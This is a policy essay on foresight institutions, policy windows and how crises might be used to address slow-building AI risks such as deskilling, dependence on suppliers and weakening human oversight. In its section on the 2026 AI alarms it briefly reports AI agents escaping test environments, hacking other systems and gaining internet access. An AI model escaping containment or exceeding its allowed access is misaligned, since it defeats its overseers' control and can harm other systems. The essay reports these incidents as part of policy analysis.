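Much of the evidence that OTA had influence comes from its supporters. They credited its work on the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers with saving $368 million, enough to pay for the office for more than 16 years. The estimate assumes that Congress would otherwise have approved the whole plan. Bruce Bimber interviewed people in and around Congress for *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) and argued that OTA had deliberately made itself useful to both parties by staying neutral. Its neutrality won it many satisfied readers, but apparently too few people willing to defend it when Congress needed something to cut.

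In a 2019 review for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration found that, with OTA gone, lawmakers still lacked some of the scientific advice they needed. It recommended strengthening Congress's existing research and audit offices instead of reviving OTA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, set up a larger team for technology assessments that year.

Singapore's centre is the hardest to evaluate. Officials there describe foresight as a normal part of planning, and the unit's position gives it a good chance of being heard. But much of what reaches ministers is confidential, and there seems to be no independent audit of whether the centre's work has changed their decisions. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the centre has never gone through a change of ruling party.

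Supporters of foresight often point to accurate warnings. CNAS (2025), an American defence think tank, credits the Office of Net Assessment with anticipating China's military challenge several decades ahead, and describes it as a tiny operation with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. Accurate warnings are evidence of good analysis, but planners still have to use them. The 2017 Global Trends report included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced international travel. Covid arrived three years earlier, and the United States was poorly prepared.

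### What helped some bodies to last

| Body | Legal basis | Main power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's committee | Parliament's own rules | Drafts parliament's reply to the government | Permanent since 2000 and active in 2026 |
| Singapore's centre | A government decision | Access to senior officials | In the Prime Minister's Office since 2015 |
| Wales's commissioner | A 2015 law | Public bodies must answer | Current term runs until 2030 |
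| OTA | A 1972 law | Studies that committees requested | No funding since 1995 |
| Israel's commission | A 2001 law | Could hold up bills | Vacant from 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman | A 2007 law | Could go to court | Merged into another office in 2012 |
| Office of Net Assessment | A defence department directive | Direct advice to the defence secretary | Abolished and then restored with less money in 2025 |
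| Strategic Futures Group | A decision within ODNI | None | Abolished in 2025 |

Establishing a body by law has not been enough to protect it. Laws created four of the eight bodies, and three of those four lost their money, their post or their independence. Legal status did affect how the losses happened. Hegseth and Gabbard could each close an office with a signature, whereas politicians in Israel and Hungary had to change the law in parliament. Even that protection is incomplete, since Congress closed OTA through the budget and the Israeli parliament left a post empty for four years.

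Finland's committee is unusual because politicians do the work themselves. Abolishing it would take a committee seat from 17 MPs, so every large party would have members with a reason to object. The committee also costs little beyond a small staff and its studies. Both parties helped run OTA through its board, but the board's 12 members were a small fraction of Congress, and everyone else could treat the office as an outside expense.

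None of the eight controlled much money or had a formal role in setting the national budget. The Singaporean centre comes closest, because it works beside officials who coordinate priorities across ministries. The Welsh commissioner can criticise a budget but depends on the Welsh government for funding. A foresight unit that reports after the finance ministry has settled spending plans can do little more than criticise them.

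Foresight units may survive more because current leaders find them useful than because of any formal protection. Singapore's officials want scenarios because they have to plan ports, water systems and housing that will last for decades. The Finnish committee gives MPs access to experts and a break from party disputes. The American trends report was less useful to an administration that disagreed with its conclusions. The danger is that a unit that wants to stay in favour may leave out whatever its readers would dislike.

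### The price of power

Shoham could delay bills and Fülöp could take officials to court, and both lost their positions. Finland's committee can do neither and has lasted more than 30 years. These cases might suggest that a guardian can last only if it has little power.

Eight cases can't establish such a rule. Five of the eight bodies closed, merged or shrank. If power made no difference and every body was equally likely to be among those five, there would be a 36 percent chance that both powerful bodies were among them (10 of the 28 possible pairs). Weak bodies don't always survive either, since the two American offices that closed in 2025 could not delay anything.

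The choice of cases also skews the evidence. Writers on foresight keep returning to the same examples because they ended dramatically or because other countries admire them. They rarely mention small units that ministries quietly merged or that have worked for years without attention. OTA's story also includes its influence in Europe, where the British and German parliaments set up technology assessment offices partly on its model around 1990. Those offices outlived it.

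Still, the mechanism is plausible. A politician whose bill is late knows who caused the delay, while the people who benefit may not be born yet. The Welsh design avoids some of this conflict by leaving ministers free to refuse if they explain why. Explaining a refusal is easier for them than accepting a delay, so they have less reason to abolish the commissioner, but also less reason to change course. For slow-building AI risks, where the evidence is often uncertain, requiring ministers to explain themselves seems a better starting point than letting a guardian block decisions. A guardian who wrongly stopped a hospital from buying an AI tool would harm patients and would soon lose that power.

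### Britain's two lists of risks

The UK has no national commissioner for future generations, but its Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science wrote the Chronic Risks Analysis, which the government published on 8 July 2025 to complement the National Risk Register.

In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government explained why it had separated chronic risks from acute ones. Chronic risks require changes in strategy or policy, whereas acute risks may require the emergency services. Addressing the slow causes lets officials act before an emergency develops.

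Academics and other departments challenged the evidence for each entry, and workshops supplied scenarios where the government had none. The UK government also provides instructions for organisations that want to do something similar. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes a short scenario in which they combine. It works out the effects over the next few years, then over up to 20 years, and chooses three responses to start with.

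A hospital could use this method to combine the AI entry with the one on dominant technology companies. In the first few years of the scenario, the hospital might save money by using one supplier for scans, records and appointments. After five years, few of its younger staff would have worked without the software. After ten, the supplier could double its prices and the hospital would have to pay. The exercise would give managers a reason to keep a second supplier or practise working by hand while doing so was still cheap.

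The AI entry is uneven. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, energy use and the concentration of the market in a few companies. It also includes one slow effect that AI policy often neglects, which is that the government will collect less income tax if fewer people have jobs. But it mentions deskilling only as a way some jobs could open to more people. Its main text does not cover doctors losing the ability to work without AI, or the weakening of human review. Someone who used the entry as a checklist would miss these two risks, which are among the easiest slow-building risks to observe.

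The entry's list of responses is also modest: the AI Security Institute, a health service AI laboratory and a programme of security research. The government warns that such examples "may not represent current government policy", so the entry does not commit any department to action.

Acute risks receive firmer treatment than chronic ones. Each has a lead department that must assess and plan for it, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report after the first year. Officials update the classified version of the acute list on a rolling basis, and outside experts review the changes. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office also trialled independent panels that will examine plans for the largest emergencies. The chronic list is a snapshot. Ministers have promised a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. By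 then the current entry on AI will be four years old, and the technology will be very different.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reported that it had dropped one risk, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because Britain had greatly reduced its dependence on them. This is a rare example of a government removing a risk from its list by reducing a dependence, and it came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made the danger obvious. This suggests that a country can replace a supplier quickly when it has to, though another source of gas is easier to find than another company with the same AI model and all of a ministry's data.

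The duty to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse usefully links the two lists. The UK government gives the example of AI that automates cyberattacks and makes them easier for less skilled criminals. Such links bring AI to the attention of officials who prepare for emergencies. The duty helps less with a chronic risk that isn't tied to an acute one, such as a gradual loss of skill among judges.

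### What foresight units have produced on AI

Finland's committee published an AI-assisted study of 100 technologies that could transform society between 2026 and 2045. The European network of parliamentary technology offices (EPTA) presents the study in *Societal transformations 2026–2045*. Readers can load the research into a chatbot and ask it questions, which may help a busy MP find the relevant part of a very long report. The instructions focus on ChatGPT, the service Finns use most, so they may also slightly increase dependence on it, a risk that such a report might warn about.

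The committee also heard from researchers, companies and the city of Helsinki for the Parliament of Finland's report *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026). In April it made a proposal on relations between generations, according to SOIF, a British organisation that promotes foresight. The committee is active and brings long-term subjects to MPs without a crisis, but none of this work is a decision about AI.

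British officials have written five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* quotes the hope that departments will use them as "a shared baseline" for long-term planning. The names refer to the speed of AI progress, so a slow-building risk could appear in any scenario. Rapid progress could worsen dependence and the loss of skills, because organisations would have less time to notice them. The technology department also keeps a register of AI risks, as Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026.

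The first year's progress report is less specific about action on AI than on another chronic risk, the loss of wildlife and ecosystems. After an assessment of how that loss could threaten national security, the government took the small but definite step of commissioning a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning. On AI, the report recognises large risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, but promises only to "continue to explore the challenges".

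In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over part of the old role of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its assessment *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) covered energy and water use as well as possible harm to people, and found that companies disclosed too little for a reliable estimate. Like OTA, GAO gave lawmakers options without choosing one. The intelligence agencies' long-range report discussed AI in its 2021 edition, but Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, abolished the group that wrote it, and the report has no successor.

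It is hard to name a decision on lost skills, weakening oversight or dependence on AI providers that followed from any of this work. Some of it is only months old, and advice can take years to have an effect. The Climate Change Committee had to repeat its advice on overheated buildings for a decade. But nobody is required to respond to most of these documents, either. The IT outage of July 2024 prompted the clearest recent change in how Britain plans for digital dependence. Within two years, "digital resilience failure" had been scored and added to the main list in the risk register.

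## Using a crisis to act on slower risks

The 2024 IT outage showed that a single failure can change official plans faster than years of foresight work. People who worry about a slow-building risk can prepare a proposal before a sudden event makes leaders want to act, then try to make the response cover the slower danger too.

### The policy window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what leaders are willing to do. A policy window is the limited period when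 a problem, a ready proposal and political will come together.

A proposal usually has to be ready before leaders turn their attention to a problem. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), leaders often move on to another subject before anyone can work out a solution from scratch. Specialists may circulate an idea for years, and it tends to survive if it looks workable and affordable, fits their values and has some chance of winning over politicians and the public. Leaders may also give a problem lasting attention only once they know that a solution exists. Most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them. A campaigners' guide in the Commons Library lists several reasons, such as key staff changing or supporters failing to agree on a single proposal.

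A hypothetical example shows the value of drafting a law before a crisis. Suppose that a serious AI incident has a 20 percent chance of opening a window for legislation in any year, that each window lasts three months, and that drafting a good law takes a year. A team that starts drafting after the incident will miss the window, but a team with a finished draft has a 67 percent chance of at least one opportunity within five years. If only one window in four leads to a law, the prepared team still has about a 23 percent chance of getting one passed in that time.

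Some policy windows open on schedule, for example when a law comes up for renewal. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, examined how often Canadian MPs mentioned six subjects between 1977 and 1992, and found that mentions of all six rose and fell in cycles. Acid rain had yearly and half-yearly cycles, and nuclear power had cycles of four and six months. Cycles this short may mostly reflect the parliamentary timetable, and MPs can mention a subject without acting on it. Still, the cycles are evidence that politicians also take up subjects when nothing has gone wrong. Howlett also describes "spillover" windows, in which a window already open for one subject lets a related one onto the agenda. Slow-building AI risks would often have to reach the agenda this way.

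### What makes an event count

Thomas Birkland, who has studied earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event. He defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals a possible future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies this definition to Covid. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will attract.

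Many crises attract less attention than one might expect. DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues compared disease outbreaks with mentions in *The New York Times* and the record of Congress from 1995 to 2020. Only SARS and Covid had a statistically clear effect on both. The 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic did not. In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland could name only one hurricane, Andrew, that had changed American state policy as much as events such as the 1994 Northridge earthquake.

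A single event rarely opens a window for policy change. More often, the window opens after several events, when officials can no longer treat the latest as a fluke. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, adds that much depends on whether the cause is clear and whether organised groups are ready to campaign. He also cites research by Schiff (2024) on social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI's economic effects influenced what members of Congress discussed, but public attention to its ethics did not. Job losses may therefore reach the agenda more easily than the gradual loss of human judgement.

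Visible damage also helps a crisis lead to action. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper by Birkland (2019), compares the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Pictures of oil-covered birds in Alaska put the oil industry on the defensive, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the spill, following a long deadlock. Three Mile Island did no visible damage, so the nuclear industry could present it as proof that its safety systems worked. An AI company that catches an escaped agent before it does much harm could make the same argument, and the company might be partly right.

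Windows have no standard length. Birkland looked for effects over the two years after an event, but public interest can fade much sooner. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, reports that interest generally fades within a month of a mass shooting. The Oil Pollution Act took far longer than a month to pass, which suggests that organised groups and interested legislators can keep working after most people have stopped paying attention.

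### When events lead to learning

Governments can pass a law after a disaster without learning much from it. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Conservatives had wanted many of its surveillance and prosecution provisions for years. The national commission on the attacks started work more than a year later and reported in 2004. By then, Congress had also created the Department of Homeland Security. Birkland now calls his earlier theory, that disasters prompt people to learn about the real causes, "at best incomplete".

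Congress passed 11 laws on the Covid pandemic between March and August 2020, including one that authorised $2 trillion in economic relief. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the immediate effects and did nothing to prevent another pandemic. That focus was reasonable during an emergency, but prevention had to wait for a later opportunity. For example, Congress did not create the White House pandemic office until almost three years after the outbreak began.

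Learning can also happen before a disaster. Human cases of bird flu accumulated slowly for several years from the mid-2000s without becoming a pandemic, and American officials used the time to revise their emergency organisation and the liability rules for vaccine makers. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and sudden events lie on a continuum, and that a fast-rising indicator can attract attention much as a disaster does. This is encouraging for slow-building AI risks, although officials already knew what an influenza pandemic could do and have no comparable memory of a society that lost too many of its skills.

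### Three crises in the Chatham House paper

Wilkinson and colleagues argue in a Chatham House paper that governments should prepare now for the political opening an AI crisis would create, because rivalry between states blocks most binding agreements today. They draw lessons from three earlier crises.

| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | Covid, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | More than 7 million recorded deaths |
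| Who led the response | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Security companies and a new British cyber agency | National governments, mostly separately |
| Lasting change | New rules and stronger supervision for banks | Better cyber response in Britain, little internationally | Little international change, in the paper's assessment |

Wilkinson and colleagues identify four factors that helped or hindered reform:

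- **Framing:** people have to see the incident as a shared threat and not as one organisation's mistake.
- **Authority:** someone with accepted expertise has to be able to decide quickly.
- **Existing channels:** laws, forums and procedures have to be in place before the crisis.
- **Incentives:** the main governments and companies need reasons to keep the reform going afterwards.

The recommendations follow from these factors. Governments would draft treaty texts in advance, in sections they could combine to suit the crisis, and agree on "red lines" for unacceptable uses of AI. AI institutes would get formal emergency duties and the money to carry them out. Their international network could host expert teams to help any member country diagnose a failure. Developers would build in ways to shut down a model. Governments would set up direct lines between officials, like the Cold War hotline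 between Washington and Moscow. Officials would also use exercises to practise explaining a crisis to the public without causing panic.

The paper's best example of a text drafted in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in fridges and air conditioners. The United States had led work on a draft years before other governments were ready to agree. But governments reached the agreement through the regular meetings of an existing treaty, not in response to a sudden disaster, so the example supports early drafting better than it supports waiting for a crisis.

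### How far the three cases can be trusted

Wilkinson and colleagues chose the cases because they differed in global impact and in how governments responded. This variety makes them useful for collecting ideas but poor for testing causes. Four factors that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and three cases can cover at most three of them. The crises also differed in sector, length and death toll, any of which might explain the results just as well.

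All three are also crises that happened, so they cannot show that lasting rules seldom come from foresight. That would require a comparison with rules that governments agreed in calmer times, such as the Kigali Amendment or Britain's Climate Change Act. The verdicts on success are debatable too. Wilkinson and colleagues say the financial crisis harmed all the major economies at once, giving them a common interest, but China and India kept growing through it. They also judge the response to Covid rather harshly, given that the pandemic led governments to amend the International Health Regulations.

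The financial crisis is the most useful precedent for slow-building risks. Large banks had grown and become more entangled over many years, and the crisis led supervisors to start scoring them every year. A sudden event thus produced a permanent check on a gradual build-up. But that build-up had helped cause the crisis, so nobody had to argue that it was relevant. It would be harder to use a cyberattack to win support for measures against the loss of medical skills.

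The damage from WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, also had a slow-building cause. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. The attack cost the health service £92 million. The British reforms that Wilkinson and colleagues describe gave cyber risks a clearer place in the national emergency system. Better coordination during an attack is valuable, but it does not get fixes installed on old computers.

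### The AI alarms of 2026

The year 2026 offers an early test of these ideas, because several alarming events followed one another within months.

- In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network.
- On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).
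- On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, as Axios reported at the time.
- In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company.
- From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
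- By mid-October, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Coxon's resignation seems to have influenced Congress as much as the technical incidents did. People close to negotiations between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune said the resignation was the main reason for the senators' work on a bipartisan safety bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). A resignation does no physical damage, but it resembles what Kingdon called a symbol, which attracts attention because it confirms a worry people already have.

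Attention did not quickly lead to new law. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. A day later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut". Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) pointed to President Trump's continued opposition to regulation. Some of the researchers whom Signé reviews separate an "agenda window", which produces a proposal, from a "decision window", in which politicians adopt it, and Congress had clearly reached only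 the first.

However, attention to the subject continued after the elections. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members already planning for the Congress that meets in January, and cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Repeated incidents may be sustaining attention longer than a single event would have.

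### Which responses reach a slow risk

Most of the responses deal with the danger that caused the alarm. The table shows what else they might cover, on the most favourable reasonable reading.

| Response | Main danger | Slow-building risk it might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary US testing framework | A dangerous new model | Loss of visible reasoning, if testers track it |
| Three proposals in Congress | A dangerous new model | Automation of AI research |
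| Expected EU investigations | Agents that escape from tests | Weakening oversight at two companies |
| US–China talks | An incident or a military mistake | Loss of human control over military decisions |

President Trump's executive order of June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use this access to compare each model with the last and notice gradual changes in how models reason. But they would learn little about whether hospitals can still work without the models. The Information reported in November that the administration had refused to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot see what officials measure. A White House group called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If the same auditors return every year, they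 could show whether human oversight inside the companies is weakening.

The three proposals in Congress go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could slow the automation of AI research.

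These measures focus on AI developers. Evaluators inside an AI company could see its oversight weaken, but they would not see a benefits office stop training employees to process claims by hand. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. Any bill Congress does not pass by early January will lapse.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents as soon as December. Investigators could also address a slow-building risk by asking how each company's monitoring had changed as it ran more agents. However, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests involved.

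In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this promise. Even with a written promise, the two countries would need some way to tell whether an officer was deciding or just approving whatever the software recommended.

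The June export action supports one of the Chatham House lessons. The Commerce Department moved quickly because it already had the power to act, whereas Congress needed to pass a new law. But export controls were made for another purpose, which limits what they can do. They can force a company to withdraw a model, but they cannot require a ministry to keep a second supplier.

### Three ways to attach a slow risk to an urgent one

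After an accident, a government can ask investigators to examine the conditions that built up beforehand as well as the immediate cause. Britain's Covid Inquiry looked back at more than a decade of planning, which is how it found that the country had prepared for the wrong disease. If an AI agent escaped, investigators could ask how many agents each human reviewer had to supervise a year earlier and how many errors reviewers had missed.

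A wider inquiry takes longer, and its findings may arrive after leaders have lost interest in acting. The Covid Inquiry's first report came more than four years after the pandemic began. Governments could ask for two reports, one on the immediate cause within about six months and another on the slower causes within 18. The inquiry's founding document should include the second deadline, because few ministers will want to add it once the crisis is out of the news.

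A law passed in response to a crisis can create a permanent body that later warns leaders about different, slower risks. The US Congress set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The council brings financial regulators together and must report to Congress every year on emerging threats, including ones unrelated to that crisis. In 2023 it listed AI as a vulnerability in the financial system for the first time.

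The council's power to act has proved weaker than its power to warn. It chose four large companies outside banking for closer supervision, but by the end of 2018 a court or the council had released all four. The law could give an AI regulator in the Commerce Department the same duty to report on emerging risks and include a short list of slow-building ones. Without that list, the regulator would probably spend most of its time on the next model release.

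Lawmakers can add a **review clause** to an emergency law, requiring a new vote after a few years. This gives them a known date on which to consider slower risks. Before the vote, an independent body would report on whether the law had worked and which slower risks had grown since it passed. For example, a law on dangerous AI agents might come up for review after three years, with a report on the quality of human supervision due six months earlier. Emergency powers should expire unless legislators renew them, but the duty to collect data should continue, because a gap would make trends harder to see.

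### The dangers of using a crisis

Lawmakers may write rules that fit only the last event. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and schools. According to Birkland, Congress mostly settled on harsher punishment and more money for school security, which were easy to legislate. An AI law might similarly require stronger barriers around test environments and ignore agents that companies have already released. Drafters can reduce this danger by checking a proposal against several other possible accidents. That takes time, which is another reason to start drafting before the crisis.

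Emergency powers can also outlive their purpose. Congress set 16 sections of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date therefore makes lawmakers debate a power again, but they can still choose to keep it. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts to limit any crisis powers over AI, and they want governments to be open about how they use those powers. These safeguards matter most for powers to demand data or shut down a service, which a government could use against its critics.

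A crisis can also push other risks off the agenda. After the 2001 attacks, the US government concentrated on homeland security and paid less attention to natural disasters. Birkland's research on Hurricane Katrina in 2005 found that this shift weakened the government's disaster management more than the division of power between Washington and the states did, according to a Scholars Strategy Network profile of him. The AI alarms of 2026 could have a similar effect if institutes move researchers from studies of human oversight to urgent cyber tests. Reserving staff for slow-building risks would help, though in a real emergency some of them may be more useful elsewhere for a few weeks.

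Finally, campaigners may exaggerate. People can attach almost any cause to an event once it becomes a symbol, and someone who has worried about AI dependence for ten years will be tempted to blame it for the next power cut. That claim might win a vote, but an inquiry could later prove it wrong and make the campaigner's next warning easier to dismiss. It is safer to say whether the slow risk caused the event, made it worse or only resembles it. Dependence on AI, for instance, only resembles the cause of the 2024 outage.

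Critics may still object that using a crisis is a way to pass measures voters would reject in calmer times. They can cite the Patriot Act as a strong example. Advocates can partly answer this objection by publishing their proposals, with the likely costs, before any crisis. Opponents then have time to find faults in the proposals, and legislators who have to vote within weeks will at least have heard the arguments against them.

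## Whether attention is the obstacle, and how AI differs from climate and pandemics

Reports, triggers and protected budgets help only if leaders would do more about slow-building AI risks once they paid attention to them. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that they would. In a Chatham House paper, they write that international AI governance has failed "not due to a lack of foresight" but because the politics and economics of AI make agreement close to impossible.

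### The case for deadlock

The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, and each has a reason to avoid binding international limits. The United States can regulate its own companies alone, so a treaty offers it little. China cannot accept outside inspectors who would need access to a model's confidential weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Britain and other middle-sized powers hope AI will bring investment, and many poorer countries depend on technology from one of the two leaders. Politicians can also cite the AI race to argue against caution at home. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, equated calls for better safety infrastructure with deliberately giving up the race.

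Companies have far more money than the bodies that supervise them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. At that rate, they invest as much in a little over two hours as the £100 million Britain first committed to its AI institute. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce the AI Act. Supervising models is a different job from building data centres and need not have the same budget, but a regulator without computing power or skilled staff has to rely on what developers choose to tell it.

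Restraint is also expensive for a company that takes the danger seriously, because a developer that holds back a model bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to other people. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for addressing the risks, but judged users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable. More attention from ministers does not change this unless they use it to change developers' incentives.

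Events in 2026 partly support the deadlock argument. Attention to AI in Washington rose sharply in the autumn, but Congress had still not passed a law on it by early December. However, Wilkinson and colleagues also call AI "a peripheral concern to decision-makers" and say that the diplomats who would negotiate agreements are largely unaware of its implications. If they are right, inattention is part of the obstacle too.

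The deadlock argument also applies mainly to treaties and the most capable models, whereas governments can address many slow-building risks at home. A health ministry doesn't need China's agreement to have its doctors practise working without software or to keep a register of its AI suppliers, so deadlock is a poor explanation for the lack of such measures. These measures cost money, and the competitive pressure behind gradual disempowerment affects them too, but keeping a second supplier costs much less than stopping work on a leading model.

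### What attention did for the climate

Climate policy shows how little attention can achieve when action is expensive. Global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, according to *UNEP*, Carbon Brief's article on the UN Environment Programme's 2025 assessment. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects a 0.4 percent fall in fossil CO2 emissions in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict reduced oil use. But emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes rose slightly, and Katz-Rosene (2026) notes in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that total CO2 emissions, at 43.3 billion tonnes, would be the highest for any year.

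The outlook has nevertheless improved. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, compared with around 2.8°C under current policies. IIASA, an Austrian research institute that contributed to the UN assessment, projects 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully carry out their pledges. A change of method accounts for 0.1°C of the latest improvement. Attention doesn't explain all of the rest, since solar and wind power also became much cheaper, though public subsidies probably helped lower their cost.

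Climate change gets attention, but few governments have cut emissions enough. The European Union was the only major emitter whose emissions fell in 2024, by 2.1 percent, according to Health Policy Watch. Seven G20 members are likely to meet their 2030 targets under existing policies, while nine will probably fall short. The nine include Britain, despite its Climate Change Act.

Attention seems to have worked best when it led governments to make the alternative cheaper. For AI, governments could do the same by paying for common data formats, which would let a ministry change suppliers without rebuilding its records. Ministers could then afford to switch when a yearly report warned them about dependence on a supplier.

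### Five differences from climate and pandemics

| | Climate change | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Decades | Weeks, once an outbreak starts | Months for models, often years for dependence and lost skills |
| Agreement on the cause | Strong | Strong, once a laboratory identifies the disease | Weak for most slow harms |
| Single measure | Tonnes of greenhouse gases | Cases and deaths, with gaps | None |
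| Who holds the data | Largely public agencies and researchers | Governments and hospitals | Companies for models, users for dependence and skills |
| Gains from the cause | Large, with improving substitutes | None from the disease itself | Large, with few substitutes |

Of the ways AI differs from climate and pandemics, its speed is the hardest to accommodate in existing review cycles. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in early 2025 that the length of software task a model could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the length grows roughly threefold in a year and 380-fold in five. Dependence on AI and the loss of skills grow more slowly, but they can still become hard to reverse between reviews. If a change takes three years to become hard to reverse and is equally likely to start at any time, it has a 40 percent chance of falling entirely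 between two five-yearly reviews. With yearly reviews, about three would take place during those three years.

The duty to respond can therefore still work for AI, although AI changes faster than the climate. Reviews would have to happen at least once a year, and certain events would also have to trigger one. For example, an institute could be required to report within 60 days if a model suddenly became much better at reasoning without visible working. Targets set twelve years ahead, as carbon budgets are, would not work for AI. Funding can still be protected for five years or more, even if the priorities of the staff it pays for change every few months. More frequent reviews should contain fewer recommendations, so that officials have time to consider each one properly.

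Disagreement about causes is a greater problem for AI than for climate change or a new disease. Experts in the *Prioritization* survey each chose the three risks that worried them most, and even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of the lists. Leicht warns in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that people may recognise AI's part in a harm only after the chance for political action has passed. Accident investigators could reduce that delay by routinely asking whether AI contributed. Hospitals could also introduce a new AI tool in different departments on randomly chosen dates, so that researchers can compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't yet.

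A recurring scientific report can be useful without agreement on the cause if it sets out the competing explanations. Ministers can also respond to a recommendation while the cause is in doubt. That doubt strengthens the case for triggers that start a review rather than an automatic restriction, which may restrict the wrong product.

The lack of a single measure rules out an overall cap. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* describes METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete as the measure many observers consider most important. But METR also found that AI agents often wrote working code that people could not use without further changes. The measure also doesn't show whether a benefits office can operate without a model. A short list of separate indicators would still work, provided no one averages them into one score. In an average, an improvement in market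 competition could hide a decline in human review.

Private ownership of data is a serious obstacle to judging AI models, but less of one to judging how much institutions depend on them. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that regulators rarely have the power to make companies disclose their training data or test results. Laws would have to require disclosure before a foresight unit or scientific panel could make much use of that data. But hospitals, courts and ministries hold their own contracts, error records and staff rotas, which governments could start collecting now even if companies refused to cooperate.

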